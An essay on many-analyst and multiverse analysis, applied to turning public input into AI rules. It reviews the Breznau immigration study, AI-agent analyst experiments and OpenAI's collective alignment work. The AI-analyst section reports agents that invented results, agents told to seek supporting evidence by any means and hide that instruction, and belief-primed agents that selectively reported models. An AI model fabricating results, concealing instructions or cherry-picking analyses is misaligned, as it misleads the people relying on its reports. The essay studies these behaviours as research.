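Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran the immigration project that Saltelli and colleagues later revisited, and reported it in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams submitted their plans before running their models. Everyone who finished became a coauthor regardless of the results, so nobody needed a striking finding to get published.

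In all, 71 teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. About 58% of the estimates were not statistically significant, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reported 89 conclusions, because some gave a separate one for each of two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The paper gives the 23 as 28.5%, but the correct figure is 25.8%.) One team stopped after preliminary checks because it decided that the survey questions could not support a reliable test. A multiverse analysis normally has no branch for declining to do the analysis, though declining may sometimes be the right decision.

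Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions behind the models. They excluded 59 that only one or two teams had made, because they could not separate the effect of such a rare decision from everything else about those teams. They used the other 107 to try to explain why the estimates varied. Research design accounted for only 2.6% of the variation and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%, while about 95% remained unexplained.

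Breznau and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions. But some of it may come from the 59 rare decisions that the regressions left out, or from interactions between decisions, since the regressions could include only a few interactions at a time. In Saltelli and colleagues' simulation, interactions explained 70% of the variation.

Both projects studied a single contested question, which may have produced unusually large disagreements. But *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. Nearly 500 analysts took part and frequently reached different conclusions, according to a notice from a Max Planck institute, *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

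### Did the teams answer the same question?

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute the spread of results in the soccer study mainly to an unclear research question. As Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) summarize the problem in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, some analysts apparently asked only whether skin tone and red cards are associated, while others asked the much harder question of whether racial bias causes the cards. These questions require different control variables, so two teams could disagree without either making a mistake.

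Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, made a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams had at least two measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, on topics as different as housing and pensions. Engzell argued that the teams were testing several hypotheses and it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. Much of the variation also came from differences between results from the same team.

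Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that the results still varied widely after they adjusted for the measures each team used. Differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance, which Breznau and Rinke consider enough to matter because the teams reached conflicting conclusions. The adjustment deals with the simplest version of the objection, in which the measures differ only in their average effect. But nearly nine tenths of the variance was within teams, so most of the spread in estimates doesn't show disagreement between teams. Breznau and Rinke accept that a more specific question might reduce the variation but say the evidence doesn't yet show by how much.

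The estimates were also close together in absolute terms. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (2023) that 90% of the standardized estimates lay within 0.037 of zero. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke agreed in *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023) that effect sizes deserve more attention, but noted that many teams had still found support for the hypothesis. Similarly, two teams analyzing public input could calculate nearly the same score for a statement but put it on opposite sides of a cutoff.

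A request to "find out what the public wants from AI" would be at least as vague as the soccer question. One team might rank statements by overall approval and another by group-aware consensus, and these two metrics measure different things.

### AI analysts

With AI agents, researchers can repeat a many-analyst study hundreds of times and control both the question and what the analysts expect to find. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. One was the soccer data. Another came from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third came from a US election survey and was used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models.

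Each agent cleaned the data and chose its own variables and statistical model, but had to estimate a quantity that the researchers had fixed in advance. This largely removes the objection that the analysts answered different questions. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results. The estimates from the 3,303 runs that passed still varied widely, and in the television task they ranged from negative to positive.

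Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents received neutral instructions, while others were told to expect the hypothesis to be false or to be true. Two other versions told agents to search for supporting analyses, and the more extreme one told them to find the strongest possible evidence by any means and to hide that instruction. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme version than under the most skeptical one, by 34 percentage points in the television task and 66 in the programming task. Telling agents to expect a true or false hypothesis made much less difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had searched for support, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

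Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found larger effects from belief alone. They gave agents opposing views on four topics, including immigration and the health effects of coffee, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing views had nearly the same average results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds, and their choices of which model to report widened the gap further. This may explain why Bertran and colleagues saw only a modest effect, since their agents were not required to keep exploring.

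On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. Similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, so different interpretations of the question don't fully explain them.

Miao and colleagues mapped the possible analyses by collecting the models that agents had fitted to the immigration data, including models the agents did not report. Some agents had positive views on immigration, some had negative views, and some had no stated view. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed quality control and a methodological review. On the resulting specification curve, 71% of the estimates were negative and the rest were positive.

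The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the flow (the change in that share) tended to give positive ones. Although nobody had told the agents which measure to prefer, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows that anti-immigration agents had, and about 40% lower odds of using stocks.

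The agents' notes show how this can happen. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and adjusted for them. Readers of a finished paper would probably accept either response. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 final reports, and a majority of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 approved 31.

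### Wider range or shared blind spots?

AI analysts can try more analyses than one team is likely to write down, and Miao and colleagues put the cost of the immigration curve at about $100. But a large number of specifications doesn't guarantee variety. About 20% of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not used.

Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data. An AI auditor might have the same blind spots. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the analyst, the lowest rate of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better analyses, or the auditor may have been less critical of methods it would have chosen itself.

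Miao and colleagues also compared the human results with the range of results from the agents' specifications. If the human results were typical of that range, 5% of them should fall in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the figure was 40% for humans and 16.7% for agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human researchers.

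The agents may instead have explored a narrower range of analyses than people do, which would make ordinary human analyses look extreme. That seems at least as plausible here, because the human results appear to come from Breznau and colleagues' project, in which teams submitted their plans in advance and knew they would be coauthors whatever they found. When Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different agent system and model, the human results ranked in almost the same order. They take this as evidence that the ranking depends on the question and data rather than the agent, but two models trained on similar text could also overlook the same methods.

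AI analysts are therefore better at adding options to a multiverse than at showing that it is complete. They could suggest many ways to merge statements or form opinion groups, and the organizers could check which are defensible. But if every agent merges two statements that a participant would have kept apart, running more agents may not reveal the problem.

### A lost source of evidence in Collective Constitutional AI

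In one step of Collective Constitutional AI, three people separately merged similar statements before agreeing on one version. This came close to a small many-analyst study, and their three initial versions would have been useful data.

In a constructed example, two people sort ten statements into principles. Ana makes groups of four, three, two and one, which gives four principles. Ben does the same but splits the group of four into two pairs, which gives five. The statements form 45 pairs, and Ana and Ben disagree about only four, so they agree on 91%. That figure overstates their agreement because most of the pairs were obviously different ideas. Of the ten pairs that Ana merged, Ben merged only six.

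If the organizers kept both versions, they could rerun the later steps with each and see whether the extra principle affects the final list or the model's behavior. They could also ask the participants who wrote the four statements whether they had meant the same thing. Keeping both versions would take very little effort, since the analysts would only have to save their files before they met.

### OpenAI's two routes from answers to rules

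OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company applied two methods to the same public input to find out where people disagreed with its Model Spec, the document that states how its models should behave. The participants were the roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries whose answers also went into CoVal. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

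Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. The prompts were on subjects, such as politics or sex, where people might reasonably want different answers. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the document and ranks the same four responses by how well they follow it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the base model, the ranker agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into proposed changes.

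| | Human-led route | Automated route |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed changes | A researcher who reviewed participants' preferences as a whole | A reasoning model that examined disagreements between participants and the ranker |
| How OpenAI tested a proposal | A reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported it | The ranker applied the changed text, and OpenAI kept proposals that improved agreement with participants |
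| Reported advantage | More creative and better with nuance | Easier to use with many more participants |

The automated route had two variants. In one, the model read large batches of conversations and could look for broad patterns. In the other, it read one conversation at a time and could consider subtler issues. OpenAI reports "substantial overlap" between the two sets of proposals but gives no figure. The overlap suggests that batch size mattered little. But both variants used the same ranker and had the same goal, so the overlap doesn't suggest that a different approach would have led to the same proposals.

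OpenAI doesn't report how much the human-led and automated proposals overlapped. In one example it gives of a difference, the researcher inferred from a conversation that participants would want the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated route missed this. The two routes also tested proposals differently, so a proposal could pass one test and fail the other. If more than one researcher had worked on the human-led route, OpenAI could have checked how much its results depended on who did the work.

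OpenAI warns that the automated results can also change with the ranker's base model, because different models may interpret the same sentence of the Model Spec differently. The base model may affect the human-led route too, since both routes focused on the largest disagreements between participants and the ranker. With a different base model, the researcher could have ended up reviewing other conversations.

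OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to adopt changes to the rules that take precedence over others. The researchers also revised proposals by hand during the review. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

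### A feasible study of public input

A many-analyst study could test how much the result depends on who processes the input. Independent teams would get the same raw statements and votes, including any rejected statements that the organizers had saved. Each team would decide which statements to remove or merge, how to group participants, how to combine the votes and how to word the principles. Teams could say whether they would have kept a statement that moderators rejected, but they could rank it only if people had voted on it.

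A pilot could use the votes from Collective Constitutional AI or the rankings and criteria in OpenAI's CoVal dataset. The main study should use input from a process whose results are unpublished. Otherwise teams could look up the original constitution, and AI analysts might remember it. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents repeated the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data.

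The brief also needs careful wording. In the epidemiological study *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, the analysts answered different questions, partly because "the effect of marriage" can mean the effect of getting married or of years of living together. For public input, the coordinators could test how much the brief matters by randomly assigning half of the teams a broad one, such as "write the rules that this public wants," and asking the other half to find 60 principles with support in every opinion group. If the teams with the narrower brief agreed much more closely, much of the spread in results would come from how teams interpret the question.

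A fixed output format makes the results comparable. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review that covers many-analyst studies, excluded Breznau and colleagues' project because each team reported several results and it was unclear which to use. In an analysis of public input on AI behavior, every team could submit one ranked list of 60 principles and identify the original statements behind each principle. Researchers could then use those statements to compare the lists even when the wording differs. Teams could also mark where they would have ended the list if they had chosen its length.

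A single list would leave out some of what the teams know. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* notes that such projects often assume that teams fully endorse the data and research design. A short questionnaire would let them object to either, for example because too few people voted on some statements. Teams should also be free to conclude that the votes can't support a list at all.

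Teams would record each choice as they make it, including the alternatives they tried and dropped. They would save their work before talking to anyone outside the team, and coordinators would rerun the code to catch errors. Other teams could then review the methods without seeing the results, as in the soccer study. Comparing the teams' lists before and after this review would show whether the review makes the lists more alike.

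Blinding would keep teams from favoring the result the sponsor wants. The coordinators would hide the sponsor's name, its current rules, and the labels showing which statements the organizers wrote. Some analysts may still guess, so the coordinators should ask them at the end who they think the sponsor is and what it hoped to find. To estimate how much this knowledge matters, the coordinators could run AI analysts with and without the sponsor's rules. They should report these runs separately from the human results.

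The study needs enough teams to reveal unusual choices. If one team in ten would make a given choice, ten independent teams have a 65% chance of including at least one that makes it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 20 teams the chance is 88%, and with 30 it is 96%. The teams should also differ in background, because 30 teams of computer scientists may overlook something an experienced content moderator or a participant would notice.

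Even 30 teams would be too few to show which choices caused the differences, because each team makes many choices at once. Breznau and colleagues had more than twice as many teams and still could not explain most of the variation in their results. The coordinators could instead collect the choices from the teams' records, remove any that reviewers consider indefensible, and run the remaining combinations as a multiverse analysis.

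## How should varying results be shown and reported?

Different readers need different information from a report on a multiverse analysis of public input. A developer choosing principles to train on needs to know which ones depend on a debatable choice, and what that choice is. A participant wants to know what happened to a particular statement. On Polis they may never find out because, as Gelauff notes in *It Takes Three to Converse*, the platform doesn't tell people whether moderators accepted what they wrote. An outside critic needs to see which alternatives the organizers tried and which they ruled out, and needs enough data to try others.

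### A grid of statements and specifications

For lists of statements, the nearest equivalent of a specification curve is a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each specification. The rows are ordered by how often each statement made the list when it was available, from most to least. A panel below the grid marks the choices behind each column. The columns have no natural order, so it helps to put columns with identical lists side by side.

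This grid shows the six specifications that used group-aware consensus (GAC) in the constructed example with statements A to D. A circle means the statement got in, a dash means it ranked too low, and a cross means the specification treats it as removed before voting.

| GAC | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Adopted when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement C | ● | ● | ● | × | × | × | 3 of 3 |
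| Statement B | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 5 of 6 |
| Statement A | ● | – | – | ● | ● | ● | 4 of 6 |
| Statement D | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 of 6 |
| **Choices** | | | | | | | |
| C kept | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | |
| C removed | | | | ■ | ■ | ■ | |
| Groups P and QR | ■ | | | ■ | | | |
| Groups PQ and R | | ■ | | | ■ | | |
| Groups P, Q and R | | | ■ | | | ■ | |

The two specifications that ranked statements by overall support get their own panel:

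| Overall support | 7 | 8 | Adopted when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement C | ● | × | 1 of 1 |
| Statement A | ● | ● | 2 of 2 |
| Statement B | – | ● | 1 of 2 |
| Statement D | – | – | 0 of 2 |
| **Choices** | | | |
| C kept | ■ | | |
| C removed | | ■ | |

In a single panel, A and B would tie at six of eight. Separate panels show that B is more secure under GAC and A under overall support.

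Marking C's removals with a cross keeps readers from mistaking them for lost votes. This would matter even more in Collective Constitutional AI, where moderation excluded 852 of the 1,127 submitted statements. Dashes would make those statements look like D, which people voted on but no rule selected. Organizers could list the excluded statements separately, with the reason for each removal, instead of drawing 852 rows of crosses.

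Large grids are hard to read. Krähmer and Young (2026) estimate in *Visualizing vastness* that specification curves become illegible beyond about 200 to 300 results. With 275 statements, the 198 distinct specifications in the earlier constructed example would make a grid of 54,450 cells. An analyst can shrink the grid without losing information by merging columns that contain the same list and by naming in the text, instead of the grid, any statements that appear in every list or in none.

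Plotting only a sample of the specifications risks leaving out the most extreme results. Krähmer and Young drew 150 results at random from a simulated multiverse of 1,024. The largest result in the sample was about 8, while the largest overall was about 10. In a grid with one column per specification, an omitted column could be the only one in which a popular principle drops out.

### What other displays hide

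A single inclusion percentage fits in a headline, so people will probably quote it, but it hides the difference between the two rules and the moderator's effect on C.

A bar chart of the most influential choices could help a developer decide which choices to make more carefully next time. For statement A, it would have equally long bars for pruning and for the combination of rule and grouping. But the chart wouldn't show which option helps A, or that A fails only when two particular options are used together. It also wouldn't show participants which statements were affected.

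Krähmer and Young propose a "multiverse plot", which shows more about direction. A curve at the top shows how often each result occurs, and a heat map below shows which options are common among low, middling and high results. The plot can handle thousands of specifications because it groups similar results. For lists of principles, the curve could show how much each list overlaps with the published one, but the plot would not show which principles differ.

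Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, object that readers may mistake the peak of such a curve for the most likely answer. They also point out that a choice with many options takes up the most space even if it hardly affects the result, and that the regression coefficients printed beside the plot miss interactions.

Their alternative is a decision tree. The algorithm splits the specifications by the option that best separates high results from low ones, repeats this within each branch, and then removes the splits that explain little. In a version of the hurricane study with 144 specifications, a tree with ten final groups explained 91% of the variation. Only one group had consistently negative estimates, and the tree showed which combination of four choices led to it.

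For statement A, the tree would need only two questions: whether R counts as a separate group and, if so, whether the moderator kept C. A is left out only if both answers are yes. The tree is easier to follow than the grid, but it covers only one statement. In a larger analysis, pruning would also hide the less influential choices. Linde and colleagues call the pruning threshold a value judgment and recommend either registering it in advance or stating that it came from exploring the results.

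An interactive explorer lets readers look up the results that interest them. Simson and colleagues published one, *Using Participatory Input to Navigate the Machine Learning Multiverse*, with their study of public choices about a health-insurance model. Readers select a country and click on an option to see the path of decisions leading to it. To protect privacy, the explorer shows separate figures only for countries with at least five participants. It also leaves out the many participants who skipped a question, so it may misrepresent what the full group wanted.

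Readers of an explorer may also miss whatever they don't click on. Rohrer and colleagues note that interactive tools require readers to take an active role, and Short and colleagues think authors should explain the main findings instead of leaving readers to work them out. For public input, a report might sensibly combine a grid, a short written explanation, and a page where participants can look up their own statements.

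### Do readers understand these displays?

There is little direct evidence about what readers learn from these plots. Krähmer and Young, as well as Linde and colleagues, support their designs mainly with worked examples, which show what a careful reader could learn but not what most readers do learn. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) comes closer by studying empirically what happens when people see alternative paths through a data analysis. However, it covers analyses by AI agents, so its findings may not apply to someone checking what happened to a proposed chatbot rule.

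*Do You See What I See?* (2024), a qualitative study of line graphs, bar graphs and scatterplots, found that what people took from a chart often didn't match its stated purpose, and that the type of chart alone didn't predict what they would notice. A grid with three symbols and a panel of choices is less familiar than any of these charts, so organizers shouldn't assume that people will understand it without an explanation.

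They could test it cheaply by showing half of a group of participants the inclusion percentages for A to D and the other half the grid, then asking both halves, "Did C do badly because people disliked it?" If many people who saw the grid still said yes, the crosses would need a better explanation.

### How people want disagreements resolved

The closest evidence on what to do when results vary comes from *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025). Meyer, Kim and colleagues surveyed 357 crowdworkers in the United States (the analysis section says 358) about "multiplicity", in which equally good models make different predictions about the same person.

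Participants first read an explanation of multiplicity and had to pass a comprehension check. Each was then randomly assigned to one of eight scenarios, such as detecting tumors, choosing whose taxes to audit or upgrading airline passengers. They rated the fairness of using a model, learned that a second model agreed with experts equally often but disagreed with the first in some cases, and then rated the fairness again. Finally, they compared eight pairs of ways to settle the disagreements and chose one from each pair.

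Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random decision in only 27.9%. They also generally disliked ignoring the disagreement and keeping the first model, though they usually preferred that to a random decision. They were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model. They preferred a human expert more strongly when the stakes were high. They usually avoided options with an extra cost, but cost made no significant difference for tumor detection, access to preventive care or job probation.

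Learning about multiplicity did not significantly change overall fairness ratings (p = .70). In an exploratory analysis, ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of how appropriate it was to use the model rose by 0.13. These results are mildly reassuring for organizers who worry that admitting that results vary will destroy trust. However, Meyer and colleagues suspect that people would react more negatively if the models disagreed about their own case. A participant whose statement narrowly missed the list would be in that position.

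The dislike of ignoring disagreement probably carries over to public input, since publishing one list without mentioning the others ignores disagreement in much the same way. The preference for a human expert carries over less well. A doctor may be able to determine whether a scan shows a tumor, but experts have no such authority over which aggregation rule to use. Leaving that choice to a person could also return it to the organizers, whose discretion is the reason for the analysis.

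When asked to say in their own words how to settle disagreements, a few participants suggested consulting the person affected, for example by asking passengers how they felt about being rebooked. This suggestion fits public input better, but the survey did not offer it as an option, so we don't know how popular it would be. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people elsewhere might answer differently.

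### False assurance and misuse

Readers may take an inclusion frequency for the probability that a principle is right, an error that Rohrer and colleagues discuss as the "illusion of probability". Statement B's five out of six isn't the chance that B would win another vote, and even that chance wouldn't show whether B is a good rule. Writing "five of the six analyses we ran" may be safer than "83%", because it reminds readers where the number came from.

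Agreement among specifications can also come from a flaw they all share. When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that the author agrees with it. Gelauff was able to predict authors' real opinions from their other votes for about half of the participants' statements, and predicted that the authors disagreed with 18.5% of those. One wrong vote seldom matters, but every specification that uses the exported votes unchanged will include it, so adding more such specifications won't reveal the problem.

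A large analysis can be persuasive just because it is hard to criticize. Rohrer and colleagues point out that criticizing a single analysis already takes effort, and that criticizing hundreds may be impossible because each may have its own faults. They compare the multiverse to the standard error of a proportion, which ignores problems such as dropout and measurement error but is still a useful baseline if people remember that the true uncertainty is usually larger.

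Organizers could also choose alternatives that support the result they want. In the A to D example, an organizer who favors A could leave out the groupings in which R stands alone. A would then be included under all four remaining specifications, and B under only two. An organizer who favors B could use only the groupings in which R stands alone, and the figures would reverse. Each could give a plausible reason for the grouping and truthfully report that the favored statement was included under every specification tested.

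*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns against "participation-washing", which a narrow multiverse could contribute to. A developer might advertise that its principles held up under hundreds of analyses, even if every analysis began with the same seeds, the same moderation and a public the developer had chosen.

Registering the analysis in advance makes this harder. Short, Inceler and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this, described in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses*. The tool guides researchers through listing the options, justifying each one and, optionally, checking which are equivalent. Short and colleagues also want researchers to document which combinations they reject and why. Organizers should register their list before voting opens, when they can't yet know which statements a given grouping would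 favor.

A registered list of analyses can still be one-sided. Outside reviewers could propose additions before anyone sees the results, and open data would let critics test alternatives afterward. *Agentic Path Maps* notes that multiverses generated by AI agents could help researchers pick the results they want from a large supply, but critics can use the same agents to look for results that the organizers left out.

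### What organizers should publish

Others can repeat the analysis, or extend it, only if organizers keep the right records from the start.

| Record | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| Every vote, with its time and an anonymous participant number, before any cleaning | Repeat the exclusions and try other groupings and rules |
| Every submitted statement, including removed ones, with the reason for removal | Judge the moderation |
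| Links between original, reworded and merged statements | Trace a principle back to what participants wrote |
| The time of each moderation decision | Work out which statements each person could have voted on |
| The statements each person saw, and in what order | Tell a statement someone skipped from one they never saw |
| The software version, the settings and any changes to them | Find out how the platform chose statements and formed groups |
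| The final groups and the code for later steps | Check the published scores |

Standard Polis exports contain the votes, the statements and the final groups, but much of the rest is missing. Gelauff writes that the exports "record what happened, but almost never when". He had to use the first vote by someone other than a statement's author to estimate when moderators approved it, and the last vote it received to estimate when they removed it. This doesn't work for statements that moderators removed before anyone voted on them. Of the 119 conversations he analyzed closely, only 22 came with an end date and only nine with the setting that controls whether seed statements appear first.

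The software version matters because Polis has changed how it chooses which statements to show people. Before January 2018, for example, every statement had the same chance of being shown. Two organizers using the same settings but different versions could therefore have shown people quite different selections.

Publishing all the data may conflict with privacy, because a long record of someone's votes, combined with their age and region, might identify them. Organizers could publish the votes without demographic details and give the full records to researchers who agree to protect them.

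### Returning disputed statements to participants

Instead of settling every unstable result themselves, organizers could use the grid to find the statements whose place depends on a debatable choice, then ask participants to vote again on only those. In the example, only A and B would go to a second round, because D never gets in and the doubt about C is whether a model can follow it.

A second vote on a short list of statements would solve some of the problems of the first. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average statement received at most about 140 votes. If 500 people came back to vote on 20 disputed statements, each statement could receive 500 votes, and analysts would have few missing votes to fill in. Estimates for each group would also be more precise.

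More votes wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, which depends on how much weight bloc R's objection should have. Organizers could also ask participants how much weight to give it, before revealing which statement it affects, so that people don't choose the answer that helps their favorite.

Turnout could be a problem. In Gelauff's data, about 8.5% of participants returned to the same conversation for a second session. At that rate, about 85 of the 1,002 people in Collective Constitutional AI would have come back. The true rate may be higher, since Polis can count a returning person as a new one. A survey company that pays people to return should get considerably more of them back.

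Participants who return for the second vote may also differ from those who don't. Organizers can check this by comparing the two groups' votes from the first round. They should announce beforehand how the second vote will count, because otherwise they could choose between the two results after seeing them.
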